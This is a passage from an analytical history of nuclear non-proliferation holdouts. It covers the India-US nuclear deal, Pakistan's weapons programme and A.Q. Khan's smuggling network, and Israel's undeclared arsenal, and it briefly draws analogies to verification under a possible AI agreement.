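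India first had to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, published in March 2006, set out the plan. India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under IAEA safeguards by 2014. Eight of the 14 were new to inspection. The plan would raise the safeguarded share of capacity from 19 to 65 per cent. India alone would decide whether any future reactor was civil. Manmohan Singh told parliament that India would "not be constrained in any way in building future nuclear facilities" (Parliament of India, 2006).

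| Subject | What India accepted | What India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Permanent safeguards on 14 | Eight outside safeguards, and the sole right to classify new ones |
| Fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use | Safeguards on any future civil ones | Two at Kalpakkam outside safeguards |
| Material for weapons | Closure of CIRUS in 2010; support for talks on a treaty to end production | Freedom to go on producing it |
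| Nuclear tests | Continuation of its voluntary halt | Freedom to stay out of the CTBT |
| Exports | Controls that match the NSG's; no sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | Its own enrichment and reprocessing |

In December 2006 the US Congress passed the Hyde Act, which exempted India from the American rule against nuclear trade with countries outside the NPT. Legislators worried that trade would continue even if India conducted another nuclear test, and the act requires American nuclear exports to stop if it does. The two governments then negotiated a looser trade agreement, which lets either side end cooperation with a year's notice but prescribes no penalty for a test.

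The last three steps took about two months in 2008. In August the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement written for India. It allows India to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops arriving, so India may be able to end inspections that were meant to be permanent. In September the NSG, which works by consensus, exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on a buyer's whole programme. American cabinet members telephoned their foreign counterparts during the sessions, according to Squassoni. Diplomats from smaller member states told Perkovich they would have backed Germany if it had held out for tougher terms. Germany didn't hold out, largely because it feared India would shut German companies out of government contracts. Congress gave its final approval by 1 October, after the administration argued that American companies should not lose orders that foreign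 companies were now free to take.

### What India bought and built

India's main practical gain from the deal was uranium. In 2008 it was so short of fuel that its reactors ran at only about 40 per cent of capacity. After the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its restrictions, India signed agreements with suppliers including Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia. The World Nuclear Association reports that 14 safeguarded reactors were running at full rated capacity on imported fuel by July 2017.

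Most of the reactor sales that had attracted foreign exporters never happened. In 2010 India's parliament, mindful of the deadly 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, passed a law that let the operator of a nuclear plant recover damages from its suppliers after an accident. International practice puts that liability on the operator. GE Hitachi said in 2015 that it would not invest until the law changed. A French plan for six reactors at Jaitapur called for the first two to be ready in 2020 and 2021, but construction had not begun by mid-2026. Nor had it begun on the reactors planned by the American company Westinghouse. The law even delayed Indian-designed reactors, because local manufacturers refused to deliver parts without protection from claims.

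Russia was the exception, and began building four more reactors at Kudankulam, in the south, between 2017 and 2021. The first two of these four fall under an agreement from 1988, so the 2008 deal may have contributed little to them. In 2009 India's state nuclear company was aiming for 60 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2032, and the country now has about 8.8 gigawatts.

For 15 years, India's liability law held up the foreign reactor sales that the 2008 deal was supposed to make possible. In December 2025 India replaced that law and its 1962 atomic energy law with a single statute, the SHANTI Act. The Act opens nuclear power to private companies. It also removes the clause on suppliers' liability, according to ThePrint's (2025) report on the bill. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the Act is already in force. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* gives 21 December 2025 as its starting date,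 while CMS INDUSLAW's *SHANTI Act 2025* describes it as passed but not yet in force.

### Did the deal reward a holdout for waiting?

Critics argued that India had received the main benefit of NPT membership without its main obligation, because it could now buy the same reactors as countries that had given up the bomb and accepted inspections everywhere. Defenders answered that India was never going to disarm. The analyst Ashley Tellis, who helped to champion the deal, argued that India had chosen to keep its nuclear technology from spreading, but a later government could reverse that choice, so a binding agreement was safer. Supporters also credit the deal with two votes in which India sided with Washington on referring Iran to the Security Council. Some Indians thought their country had lost out. A Rediff columnist complained that the terms froze India as a "second-class nuclear power".

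Defenders of the deal have a fair case on trade and inspections. India put the promised reactors under safeguards, ratified the stronger inspection agreement for its civil sites in 2014, and has not tested since 1998. But much of this was less of a change than it looked, because India had already adopted the halt on testing and a Security Council resolution already required strict export controls. Five years after the deal was announced, Squassoni judged that India's conduct had "neither improved nor worsened".

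The critics' warnings about weapons have held up better. India has not signed the CTBT or stopped making material for bombs. Perkovich warned that imported fuel would let India save its own scarce uranium for military use. In 2017 the eight reactors outside safeguards were running close to capacity on Indian uranium, which fits his warning but does not show how much of their plutonium went into weapons. A large breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, also outside safeguards, started its first chain reaction in April 2026.

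It is hard to know whether tougher US bargaining would have won more concessions from India. India had long resisted both the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and a halt to fissile material production, but in 2008 it badly needed reactor fuel. The United States made little use of that need because it cared more about China.

Other governments quickly cited the deal as a precedent. Pakistan demanded the same terms, and the United States refused. China then agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, which Squassoni called a blatant violation of NSG rules. Israel proposed criteria under which it would also have qualified. In July 2008, an American told a North Korean diplomat that North Korea could not expect a reactor before it disarmed, and the diplomat answered, "You did it for India." According to Perkovich, at least one NPT member postponed accepting stronger inspections because the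 deal annoyed it.

No member has left the treaty since the 2008 deal, and no new state has followed India's route. India waited 34 years for its exemption, lost electricity generation in the meantime, and succeeded largely because it was a huge market and a possible counterweight to China. Few states that might refuse an agreement could count on both advantages. Perkovich was about right when he predicted in 2005 that the deal would do "less lasting good" than its champions hoped and "less lasting harm" than its opponents feared (quoted in Sreenivasan 2005, *The Perkovich Alternative*).

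The exemption also did not make India a member of the NSG. India applied to join in May 2016, with support from the United States and Japan, and Pakistan applied within days. China insisted that members must belong to the NPT, and the group admitted neither country when it met in Seoul that June. India can buy from the group's members, but it has no vote on their rules, including any rule on whether to sell to Pakistan.

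## Why did Pakistan build the bomb, and how did the A.Q. Khan network spread it?

Pakistan refused to sign the NPT mainly because of India. For decades its governments said they would sign when India did. The United States repeatedly tried to pay or pressure Pakistan to give up the bomb even if India didn't, but for most of the 1980s it cared more about getting Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By then one of its best-known scientists, Abdul Qadeer Khan, was selling nuclear equipment to states that had joined the treaty.

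### Defeat in 1971

In December 1971 India intervened in a civil war in East Pakistan. Pakistan surrendered within two weeks and lost the territory that is now Bangladesh. India took almost 100,000 Pakistani soldiers prisoner, according to the Nuclear Museum. Pakistan had been an American ally since 1954, but the alliance did not prevent this defeat.

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power on 20 December 1971. A month later (on 20 January 1972, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn), he called the country's scientists to a meeting in the city of Multan and told them that Pakistan needed the bomb. He gave the job to Munir Ahmad Khan, a reactor engineer from the IAEA and no relation of A.Q. Khan. In 1973 Pakistan began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, which would have given it plutonium.

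This sequence fits the security explanation better than India's does, because Bhutto decided within weeks of Pakistan losing a war. That was more than two years before India's first test, so the test made the programme more urgent but can't have started it. Pakistan's original problem was India's stronger conventional forces, which would have remained a threat even if India had given up nuclear weapons. In December 1998, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif still told President Bill Clinton that the conventional imbalance pushed Pakistan towards nuclear arms, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1998).

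Prestige played some part. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto in 1977, told a Saudi newspaper that a Pakistani bomb "would reinforce the power of the Muslim world", according to American cables collected in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). But even the Americans trying to stop the programme could see why Pakistan wanted it. During talks in Pakistan in March 1979, the deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, asked an aide whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were the country's president. The aide replied, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

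### "If India does so too"

Pakistan's offers to give up the bomb all depended on India. It had long said it would sign the NPT and the test ban treaty only when India did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. In March 1979 Foreign Minister Agha Shahi told Christopher that Pakistan would support a zone free of nuclear weapons in South Asia. If India refused, Pakistan would accept a declaration by several states to the same effect or, failing that, mutual inspections with India. In 1998 Sharif told Clinton he was "ready to drop my arsenal in the sea" if India did the same.

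In June 1979 the American ambassador in New Delhi suggested a joint agreement with Pakistan to Prime Minister Morarji Desai, who said that separate pledges would be just as good. Desai also dismissed the idea of a nuclear-free zone, and said that if Pakistan prepared to test a bomb he would act at once "to smash it". American officials recognised that any settlement would also have to include China. Pakistan was waiting for India to commit, India was concerned about China, and the treaty let China keep its weapons.

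Money, aircraft and reactors could not satisfy Pakistan's condition, because none of them changed India's nuclear capability. Among the things Washington could give Pakistan alone, only a security guarantee against India addressed the fear behind the programme. The American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, reached this conclusion in March 1979, and Zia asked for a guarantee the following year but never got one. It would have committed the United States to fight India, a much larger country that Washington also wanted as a friend. It is therefore fair to say that nothing the United States offered could have been enough, but nobody knows whether a guarantee would have worked.

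It is also unclear whether Pakistan meant its offers. Making them carried no risk as long as India could be relied on to refuse, and Pakistan sometimes used India's refusal as an excuse. In January 1979 Hummel showed Zia satellite photographs of the secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Zia called the charge "absolutely ridiculous" and invited American experts to inspect any place they liked. When Hummel tried to take up the invitation, the foreign ministry refused because India did not accept inspections either. But Pakistan could probably have built a bomb a decade or more before 1998, and it did not test one until India tested that year. If India had accepted mutual inspections, other governments would soon have found out whether Pakistan was serious.

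### Cutting aid, 1977 to 1979

The United States tried to stop the programme mainly by threatening to cut aid. Congress wrote the conditions into a series of laws. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes most of them, and Grimmett's *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001) covers the one that applied after a nuclear test.

| Law | What triggers the penalty | First penalty for Pakistan |
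|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment, 1976 | Importing enrichment technology without full safeguards | April 1979 |
| Glenn amendment, 1977 | Importing reprocessing technology | September 1977 |
| Solarz amendment, 1985 | Illegally seeking American goods for a bomb | None; aid continued |
| Pressler amendment, 1985 | No yearly certificate from the president that Pakistan has no nuclear device | October 1990 |
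| Arms Export Control Act, section 102(b), 1994 | Testing a nuclear device | May 1998 |

President Jimmy Carter's officials first considered a deal. In April 1977 Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher proposed offering Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid, a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel and help in paying for a French reactor. Carter was skeptical of most of the offer, and the army overthrew Bhutto in July. In September the administration cut off development aid, without announcing it, because Pakistan was still trying to buy the French reprocessing plant.

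American pressure worked better on France than on Pakistan. France offered to alter the plant so its output could not be used in a weapon. Zia refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they cancelled the sale in 1978. That October, the United States said it could resume aid. It was ready to approve $37 million for development and $40 million for food, and was considering another $40 million.

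By then Pakistan was well advanced on a different route, uranium enrichment. In April 1978 the CIA had judged that even a crude Pakistani device was probably many years away, but its analysts were thinking about plutonium, while A.Q. Khan's buyers were collecting parts for the enrichment plant at Kahuta. By January 1979 American intelligence believed that Pakistan might already have the main components it had lacked, and on 6 April the United States announced that it was suspending aid.

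In March 1979 two assistant secretaries of state had proposed a much bigger inducement of $290 million in military and economic aid, to be followed by talks between India and Pakistan. The proposal became known as an "audacious buy-off". A senior colleague wanted it "killed", and another official doubted that Congress would pay a country that was plainly building a bomb. The officials who drew up the options that month called the prospects of any approach "poor". After the suspension, Hummel offered to restore economic aid if Pakistan kept its enrichment to a research scale and accepted inspection of any reprocessing, but Pakistan went on building.

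Pakistan's leaders thought the country's survival was at stake, and the suspended aid was small by comparison. The United States was also largely alone. When its special envoy, Gerard Smith, toured Western Europe in November 1979 to ask for a tougher line, he found "little enthusiasm", and the British told him to solve the problem through India.

### Afghanistan comes first

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered Zia $400 million, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts." He asked for more money and for protection against India. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan, and the two governments agreed on a package of military and economic aid worth $3.2 billion over six years. Aid was to stop if Pakistan tested a weapon, but Pakistan could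 build most of what it needed without testing. Congress later extended the waiver from September 1987 to April 1990, then to 1991 and 1992, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

Officially, Washington hoped that a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb. Aid on this scale might have given Washington real influence, but only if it was willing to withdraw it. In July 1982 Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to tell Zia that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's secret nuclear purchasing, as the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* recounts. The aid continued, and by 1983 Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

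The Pressler amendment of 1985 required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. This looked like a tougher rule, but *The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that the law was designed to keep the aid flowing. It says that Pakistan knew of the amendment in advance and consented to it, on the understanding that the president would sign the certificates for as long as the aid package lasted. The law also left Pakistan room to make bomb material and prepare the parts while still plausibly not "possessing" a device.

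The Reagan administration kept aid flowing to Pakistan even after a Pakistani buyer, Arshed Pervez, was arrested in July 1987. He had tried to bribe an American customs official to export restricted metals for the nuclear programme. The head of the US arms control agency, Kenneth Adelman, wanted to end aid under the Solarz amendment, which covered this kind of illegal purchase. The State Department objected that a cut would weaken Reagan's position in talks with the Soviet Union on Afghanistan. Weeks later an American diplomat told Zia that Pakistan had enriched uranium to above 90 per cent, although Zia had promised Reagan to stay below 5 per cent. Zia laughed and said the Americans would "have to accept my word". A court later convicted Pervez, but Reagan continued the aid on grounds of national security.

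Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989. In October 1990 President George H.W. Bush declined to sign the certificate, which ended government arms sales to Pakistan and blocked the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). Pakistan's programme was still advancing, but it had passed the important technical threshold years earlier, so the biggest change by 1990 was probably that the United States needed Pakistan less.

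In the 1980s the United States chose not to threaten to abandon Pakistan, although Debs and Monteiro expect that threat to work on a weak ally. By the time the United States cut off aid, Pakistan already had what it needed for a bomb, and Washington had little left to take away. In 1994 Washington offered a one-time release from the Pressler sanctions if Pakistan capped its programme and allowed inspections, but Benazir Bhutto's government refused.

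### The offers of May 1998

After India's tests in May 1998, Clinton had about two weeks to keep Pakistan from testing too. He sent his deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, to Islamabad with General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region. According to Dawn's *Sharif govt refused to receive US N delegation*, Zinni later said that Sharif's government at first refused to receive them and that Pakistan's army chief had to arrange the visit.

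Talbott promised Sharif massive financial and military aid and an invitation to Washington, according to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024), which draws on his declassified papers. Officials announced no sum. A State Department spokesman said only that the delegation was "not going empty-handed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Gets Full-Court Press From U.S. on Tests*. Many observers expected a settlement over the F-16s. FlightGlobal reported that Pakistan had paid about $600 million for the blocked aircraft and had received neither the planes nor a refund.

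The F-16 dispute made American promises harder to believe. In December 1998 Clinton told Sharif that he was embarrassed by it and offered $350 million in cash to settle it, but he could not promise that Congress would pay the remaining $151 million. Since Clinton could not guarantee a full refund, he would have had trouble guaranteeing a large new aid programme, especially while the Pressler amendment was still in force.

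Sharif's main problem was domestic pressure to test, which he told Talbott was "mounting by the hour". Talbott said the next day that the Pakistanis saw no "magic wand" that could undo the Indian tests and had given him no list of what would persuade them to hold back (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1998). On 21 May, Clinton also asked the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to calm India's threatening talk over Kashmir, because he feared it would push Pakistan "beyond the point of restraint" (White House, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, 1998).

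Pakistan tested a week after that call, though its leaders knew that sanctions would follow and that their economy was weak. In December the finance minister told Clinton's advisers that sanctions had cut national output by 3 per cent and that debt payments took almost 60 per cent of the budget. Pakistan accepted these losses rather than leave India's tests unanswered. The American offer was mostly money and weapons, and neither account of it includes a promise to defend Pakistan against India.

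### How the Khan network worked

A.Q. Khan was a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. He stole URENCO's plans and took them home to Pakistan, where he later ran the enrichment programme at Kahuta. The Dutch suspected him of spying in 1975, and that may have been the best chance to stop him.

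Khan also needed parts, which his agents bought from ordinary engineering firms in Europe and North America. Many of the goods had civilian uses, so no single order had to look suspicious. British customs officials noticed a pattern in 1978. Britain restricted one important type of electrical equipment, but too late, and the Pakistanis learned to make their own. The United States and Britain then ran a secret campaign to persuade other suppliers to tighten their controls, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2011). West Germany, a major exporter, replied that its rules were already good enough.

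Khan's first known trade in his stolen knowledge was with China. He travelled with Pakistan's official delegation to Mao Zedong's funeral in September 1976 and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on what he had learned in the Netherlands. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) reports that Pakistan later helped China build an enrichment plant and received uranium feedstock and other help in return.

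From about 1987 Khan used his contacts to sell as well as buy. His main customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. Middlemen in Dubai handled much of the business, European suppliers provided machinery and know-how, and a factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya. Some of the goods therefore never passed through Pakistan, and its border controls would not have caught them. Libya also received warhead drawings, which foreign experts traced to a Chinese design.

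In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship, the BBC China, intercepted as it carried enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya soon agreed to give up its weapons programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and placed him under house arrest. Khan later retracted his confession and went free in 2009, according to DefenceTalk.

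### How much did the Pakistani state know?

There is little doubt that Pakistan's government backed the purchasing network. The network supplied a state weapons programme, and American officials concluded that it had Islamabad's "approval, protection, and funding". The exchange with China also looks official, given who was travelling with Khan.

It is harder to judge whether officials were involved in Khan's later sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) left this open. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan directly. When the House Committee on Foreign Affairs returned to the subject in 2007, a subcommittee chairman said that its hearing a year earlier had left "more questions than answers".

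The evidence that Pakistani officials knew about the nuclear trade is strongest for North Korea. Pakistan's government was buying missiles from North Korea in the 1990s, so the two states already had a channel for secret trade. In December 1998 Clinton warned Sharif that nuclear help to North Korea could destroy relations with the United States. Sharif told the full meeting that "we have never allowed any" exports. Alone with Clinton, he admitted to contacts with North Korea on nuclear issues but said that Pakistan had made no decision or commitment. This shows at least that the prime minister knew about the contacts five years before Khan's confession. In 2008 Khan said that the army had supervised a shipment of enrichment equipment to North Korea in 2000. He had an interest in spreading the blame, but it is hard to see how heavy equipment from a laboratory guarded by soldiers could have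 left the country without the army noticing.

The evidence on Iran is mixed. Sharif told Clinton in the same private talk that Iran's president had offered Pakistan billions of dollars for a bomb in 1991, and that Sharif had refused. Khan's associates had been selling equipment to Iran for some years by then. Sharif may not have known about those sales, or he may have distinguished between selling a bomb and selling the means to make one. The sales to Libya look most like private business, since much of the manufacturing and money was outside Pakistan. A reasonable guess is that senior officers knew of or approved some of the sales, tolerated others and missed some, because nobody wanted to supervise Khan, a national hero, very closely.

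### When a holdout becomes a supplier

Pakistan was outside the NPT, so Khan's exports did not violate it. Iran, Libya and North Korea were members when they bought from him, and they broke their obligations by hiding the purchases from inspectors. A state that refuses an agreement can thus help members cheat on it. India's refusal had already given Pakistan a reason to stay out, and Pakistan's programme then produced the designs, contacts and spare equipment that Khan sold. Copied models and smuggled chips could create a similar risk under an AI agreement.

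The damage varied with the buyer. Libya bought from the network for years but never had a working enrichment plant. Iran built its enrichment programme from designs the network sold it. North Korea already had plutonium, and enrichment gave it a second route to the bomb that was easier to hide. Iran and North Korea might have found other suppliers, but Khan saved them years of work.

Staying out of the treaty does not by itself make a state a nuclear supplier, since India also stayed out and did not follow Pakistan's example. Poverty may have made Pakistan more willing to sell. Clinton summed up Sharif's private plea for help in 1998 as "I need to be bribed by someone", which suggests that sanctions could make nuclear exports more tempting. But sanctions can't explain how the sales began, because the trade with Iran started while Pakistan was still receiving American aid.

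Treaty membership did not stop the leaks either. The original designs came from the Netherlands, and many of the parts came from firms in other member states. In April 2004, after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council tried to prevent such leaks by passing Resolution 1540. It required every state, including those outside the NPT, to control exports of nuclear technology and to outlaw private trade in it for weapons.

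## Why did Israel keep its bomb undeclared, and why did its allies accept that?

Israel also stayed outside the NPT, but unlike India and Pakistan it has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, a policy analysts call opacity. Its governments say only that Israel will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 2026 researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimated that it has about 90 warheads, the same figure as in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. Israel wanted the bomb because its leaders feared they would have to fight alone for the country's survival. It kept quiet partly to avoid a break with the United States, which has accepted its silence since 1969.

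### French help and a hidden plant

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, started the nuclear project in the mid- to late 1950s. Israel had much larger neighbours that vowed to destroy it, and no great power had signed a treaty to defend it. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes the project as a "never again" pledge, shaped by memory of the Holocaust.

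In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Very few people on either side knew that it would include a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Israel bought that plant from a French company, Saint-Gobain, under a separate contract, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020). The company kept working after President Charles de Gaulle ended his government's part in the project in 1960. In 1963 the French foreign minister assured Kennedy that Israel had to send its used fuel back to France and so could not extract the plutonium, but Israel never sent any back.

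In early 1960, American diplomats flew over the building site by helicopter and asked what it was. Their Israeli escort called it a "textile factory", according to Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026). American intelligence had identified it as a reactor by that December, and Ben-Gurion then told parliament that it was for research.

### Kennedy's pressure in 1963

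Kennedy thought that if the United States could not stop a small, friendly country from building the bomb, it would have little hope of stopping West Germany. In January 1963 American intelligence estimated that Dimona could eventually produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. In April Kennedy asked Israel to accept two American inspections a year.

Ben-Gurion avoided the question and wrote to Kennedy instead about the military union that Egypt, Syria and Iraq had just announced for "the liberation of Palestine", warning of another Holocaust. He asked for a joint American and Soviet guarantee of every border in the region and, when Kennedy turned that down, for a security agreement with the United States alone. Kennedy refused that too, because openly favouring Israel would damage American relations with the Arab states. Kennedy warned that American support for Israel would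 be "seriously jeopardized" if he could not get reliable information about Dimona, according to the letters published by the National Security Archive (2019).

Ben-Gurion resigned on 16 June, before the American ambassador could deliver the bluntest of these letters. Kennedy sent almost the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, within ten days of his taking office. Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer, and he agreed to regular visits in principle but never committed to two a year.

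Israel, like India and Pakistan, had asked for a security guarantee and been refused. It's uncertain whether one would have stopped its nuclear programme. Robert Komer, a White House adviser on the Middle East, believed that Israel would go ahead unless it got one. The State Department suggested offering security assurances in return for a freeze on nuclear weapons and missiles in both Israel and Egypt. But Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, resisted inspections, and Kennedy's envoy called off his trip to Israel. Ben-Gurion said that no guarantee or alliance was enough "without adequate independent strength", and CIA analysts suspected, probably correctly, that he wanted the bomb more than the guarantee. His successor, Eshkol, may have been easier to persuade, but the Dimona reactor was close to running when he took office.

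### What the inspectors saw

American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969, by Cohen and Burr's latest count. The State Department had wanted two visits a year because a reactor making plutonium for weapons would need new fuel about every six months, whereas a research reactor would need it about every two years. Israel allowed roughly one visit a year. Once the underground plant was running, it processed the reactor's fuel every six months.

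The American visits to Dimona were short. The 1964 team spent about 11 hours at the site, and in 1965 Eshkol allowed one day instead of the two Washington requested. Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each team. According to a 2024 Israeli television documentary, they walled off the lift to the underground plant before the Americans arrived.

Israel finished the plant in 1965 and began producing plutonium in 1966. In March 1967 the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau relayed claims from sources in Tel Aviv that the plant was finished or nearly finished and that Israel could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks. He doubted the second claim but wanted the next inspection team to look into the allegations. The team visited in late April and reported that no such plant was "in existence or under construction". About a month later, as war approached, Israel secretly assembled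 two or three nuclear devices. It planned to set one off as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger. This became public only in 2017, when a key participant's testimony appeared after his death.

The visits seem to have done more harm than good, because they made American officials confident about a site they had not fully seen. A US intelligence report from December 1960 had already stated that the complex included a separation plant. Later estimates treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided to build, and Cohen and Burr can't explain why the earlier finding disappeared. Inspectors visiting data centres under an AI agreement could make the same mistake if the host chose the date and the route.

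Israel also benefited from leaving its enemies unsure. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, wanted to tell Nasser that the inspections had found nothing, to keep Egypt from starting its own weapons programme. Eshkol preferred to keep Nasser guessing, and agreed to the reassurance only after three days of talks with Johnson in June 1964. Komer thought Israel's approach "highly dangerous" because Egypt might attack a weapons programme that Komer believed did not yet exist.

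### The understanding of 1969

The wording of Israel's public position on nuclear weapons was partly an accident. In April 1963 Kennedy unexpectedly questioned Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister, about Dimona. Peres improvised an evasive answer that stopped just short of a lie. He said that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons, and certainly not before any of its neighbours did.

In November 1968, American officials tried to make Israel sign the NPT in return for F-4 Phantom jets, and the two sides disagreed over what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons. Paul Warnke, the Pentagon's negotiator, said that having a weapon meant introducing it. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, said that a country introduced a weapon only by testing or announcing it. Warnke later told Cohen that this answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb. President Johnson told Warnke not to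 press the point, and the sale went through with each government keeping its own definition.

When Richard Nixon became president two months later, most of his senior officials wanted Israel to sign the treaty and stop developing nuclear weapons. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that a failure to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel", according to documents in the National Security Archive. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's top Middle East official, expected open pressure to cause an uproar in American politics and thought half measures would be futile. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned Nixon that Israel was more likely than almost any other country to use its weapons, according to History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*. But he also wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession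 itself", which implied that the United States could settle for secrecy. Nixon refused to hold back the Phantoms, and his officials had nothing else to threaten Israel with.

On 26 September 1969 Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. No record of what they agreed has surfaced in either country's archives, so historians have to work from what came before and after:

- **Documented:** Kissinger wrote afterwards that Nixon had told Meir his main concern was that Israel make no "visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and run no test programme. In October Rabin told the Americans that Israel would "not become a nuclear power", but he would not promise that it would not possess the weapons. In February 1970 he told Kissinger that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". The visits to Dimona had ended by then.
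- **Inferred:** Cohen and Burr (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*, think Meir probably admitted that Israel could build weapons and assured Nixon that they were a last resort. They call this "informed speculation". Nixon later said on television that he had known for certain about the bomb, but would not say how.

The claim that later presidents inherited a deal is also partly an inference, but a strong one, because they acted as if they had. In 1975 the State Department would not confirm to Congress, even in a classified hearing, the CIA's view that Israel had the bomb. According to Cohen and Burr, no president since Nixon has acknowledged the weapons or pressed Israel to join the treaty.

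Kissinger did not understand how a country could have nuclear weapons without being a nuclear power, and Rabin would say only that Israel preferred its own wording. Kissinger still advised Nixon to accept Israel's answer because it would give the US government "a rationale for standing down". Officials who wanted to believe Israel could now cite its promise, and skeptical officials had no instructions to challenge it.

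### How the bargain works

| | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What it refrains from | Testing, declaring or displaying a weapon | Pressing Israel to join the NPT, or confirming that it has weapons |
| What it gains | A deterrent that its enemies believe in, American arms, and diplomatic cover at NPT meetings | No public fight with an ally that has strong support at home, and a policy against new nuclear states that still looks intact |
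| What it risks | Little open debate at home about the weapons | The charge of a double standard, and no say over a friend's arsenal |

Israel could accept these terms more easily than India could have, because it did not need the world to recognise its status. Israel kept quiet about its bomb even during the worst days of the 1973 war, which suggests it wanted the weapon for security rather than prestige.

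As long as the United States doesn't officially acknowledge Israel's bomb, American presidents also don't have to decide whether the laws under which Pakistan lost American aid apply to Israel. It isn't clear that they would, since Israel bought its plutonium plant from France years before the laws were passed and has never acknowledged a test. Acknowledging the bomb might lead to sanctions or an arms embargo, according to Egypt Independent, and Israel receives nearly $4 billion a year in American military aid.

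### The 1995 resolution and the 2015 conference

American officials knew early on that they might take the blame for Israel's bomb. In 1963 Kennedy told the French foreign minister that an Israeli bomb would let the Soviet Union "indict us before world opinion, and perhaps not without reason". The issue later caused serious trouble inside the NPT.

Before members made the treaty permanent in 1995, Egypt and other Arab states objected to giving up the bomb for good while Israel stayed outside the treaty. To win them over, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution on the Middle East. It called on every state in the region to join the treaty, accept safeguards and work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution did not name Israel, but by the end of 1997 Israel was the only state in the region that had not joined.

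The sponsors had promised something they could not deliver without Israel, which had agreed to nothing. In 2010 the treaty's members decided to hold a conference on the zone in 2012. In November 2012 the United States announced that it would not take place. At the 2015 Review Conference, Arab states led by Egypt wanted the UN Secretary-General to convene one by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the text because it set a deadline and allowed the process to begin without Israel's consent. Four weeks of talks ended with no agreed document, which was the result wanted by Israel, which attended only as an observer.

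No Arab state left the treaty over this, so the practical damage was limited. But Arab governments had accepted permanent membership partly in exchange for the resolution, and they could fairly say they had received nothing in return. The United States had also given more weight to a state outside the treaty than to a large group of members. Cohen and Burr argued in 2006 that the 1969 bargain had become a burden for Washington because it invited accusations of a double standard. They had doubts about the American nuclear deal with India, then under negotiation, but thought it was at least an attempt to address the problem openly.

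### Did silence stop the neighbours from building a bomb?

Defenders of keeping the bomb undeclared argue that this prevents an arms race. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement "may increase pressures on other countries in the region to follow suit". Arab leaders would find a declared arsenal harder to ignore than a rumoured one.

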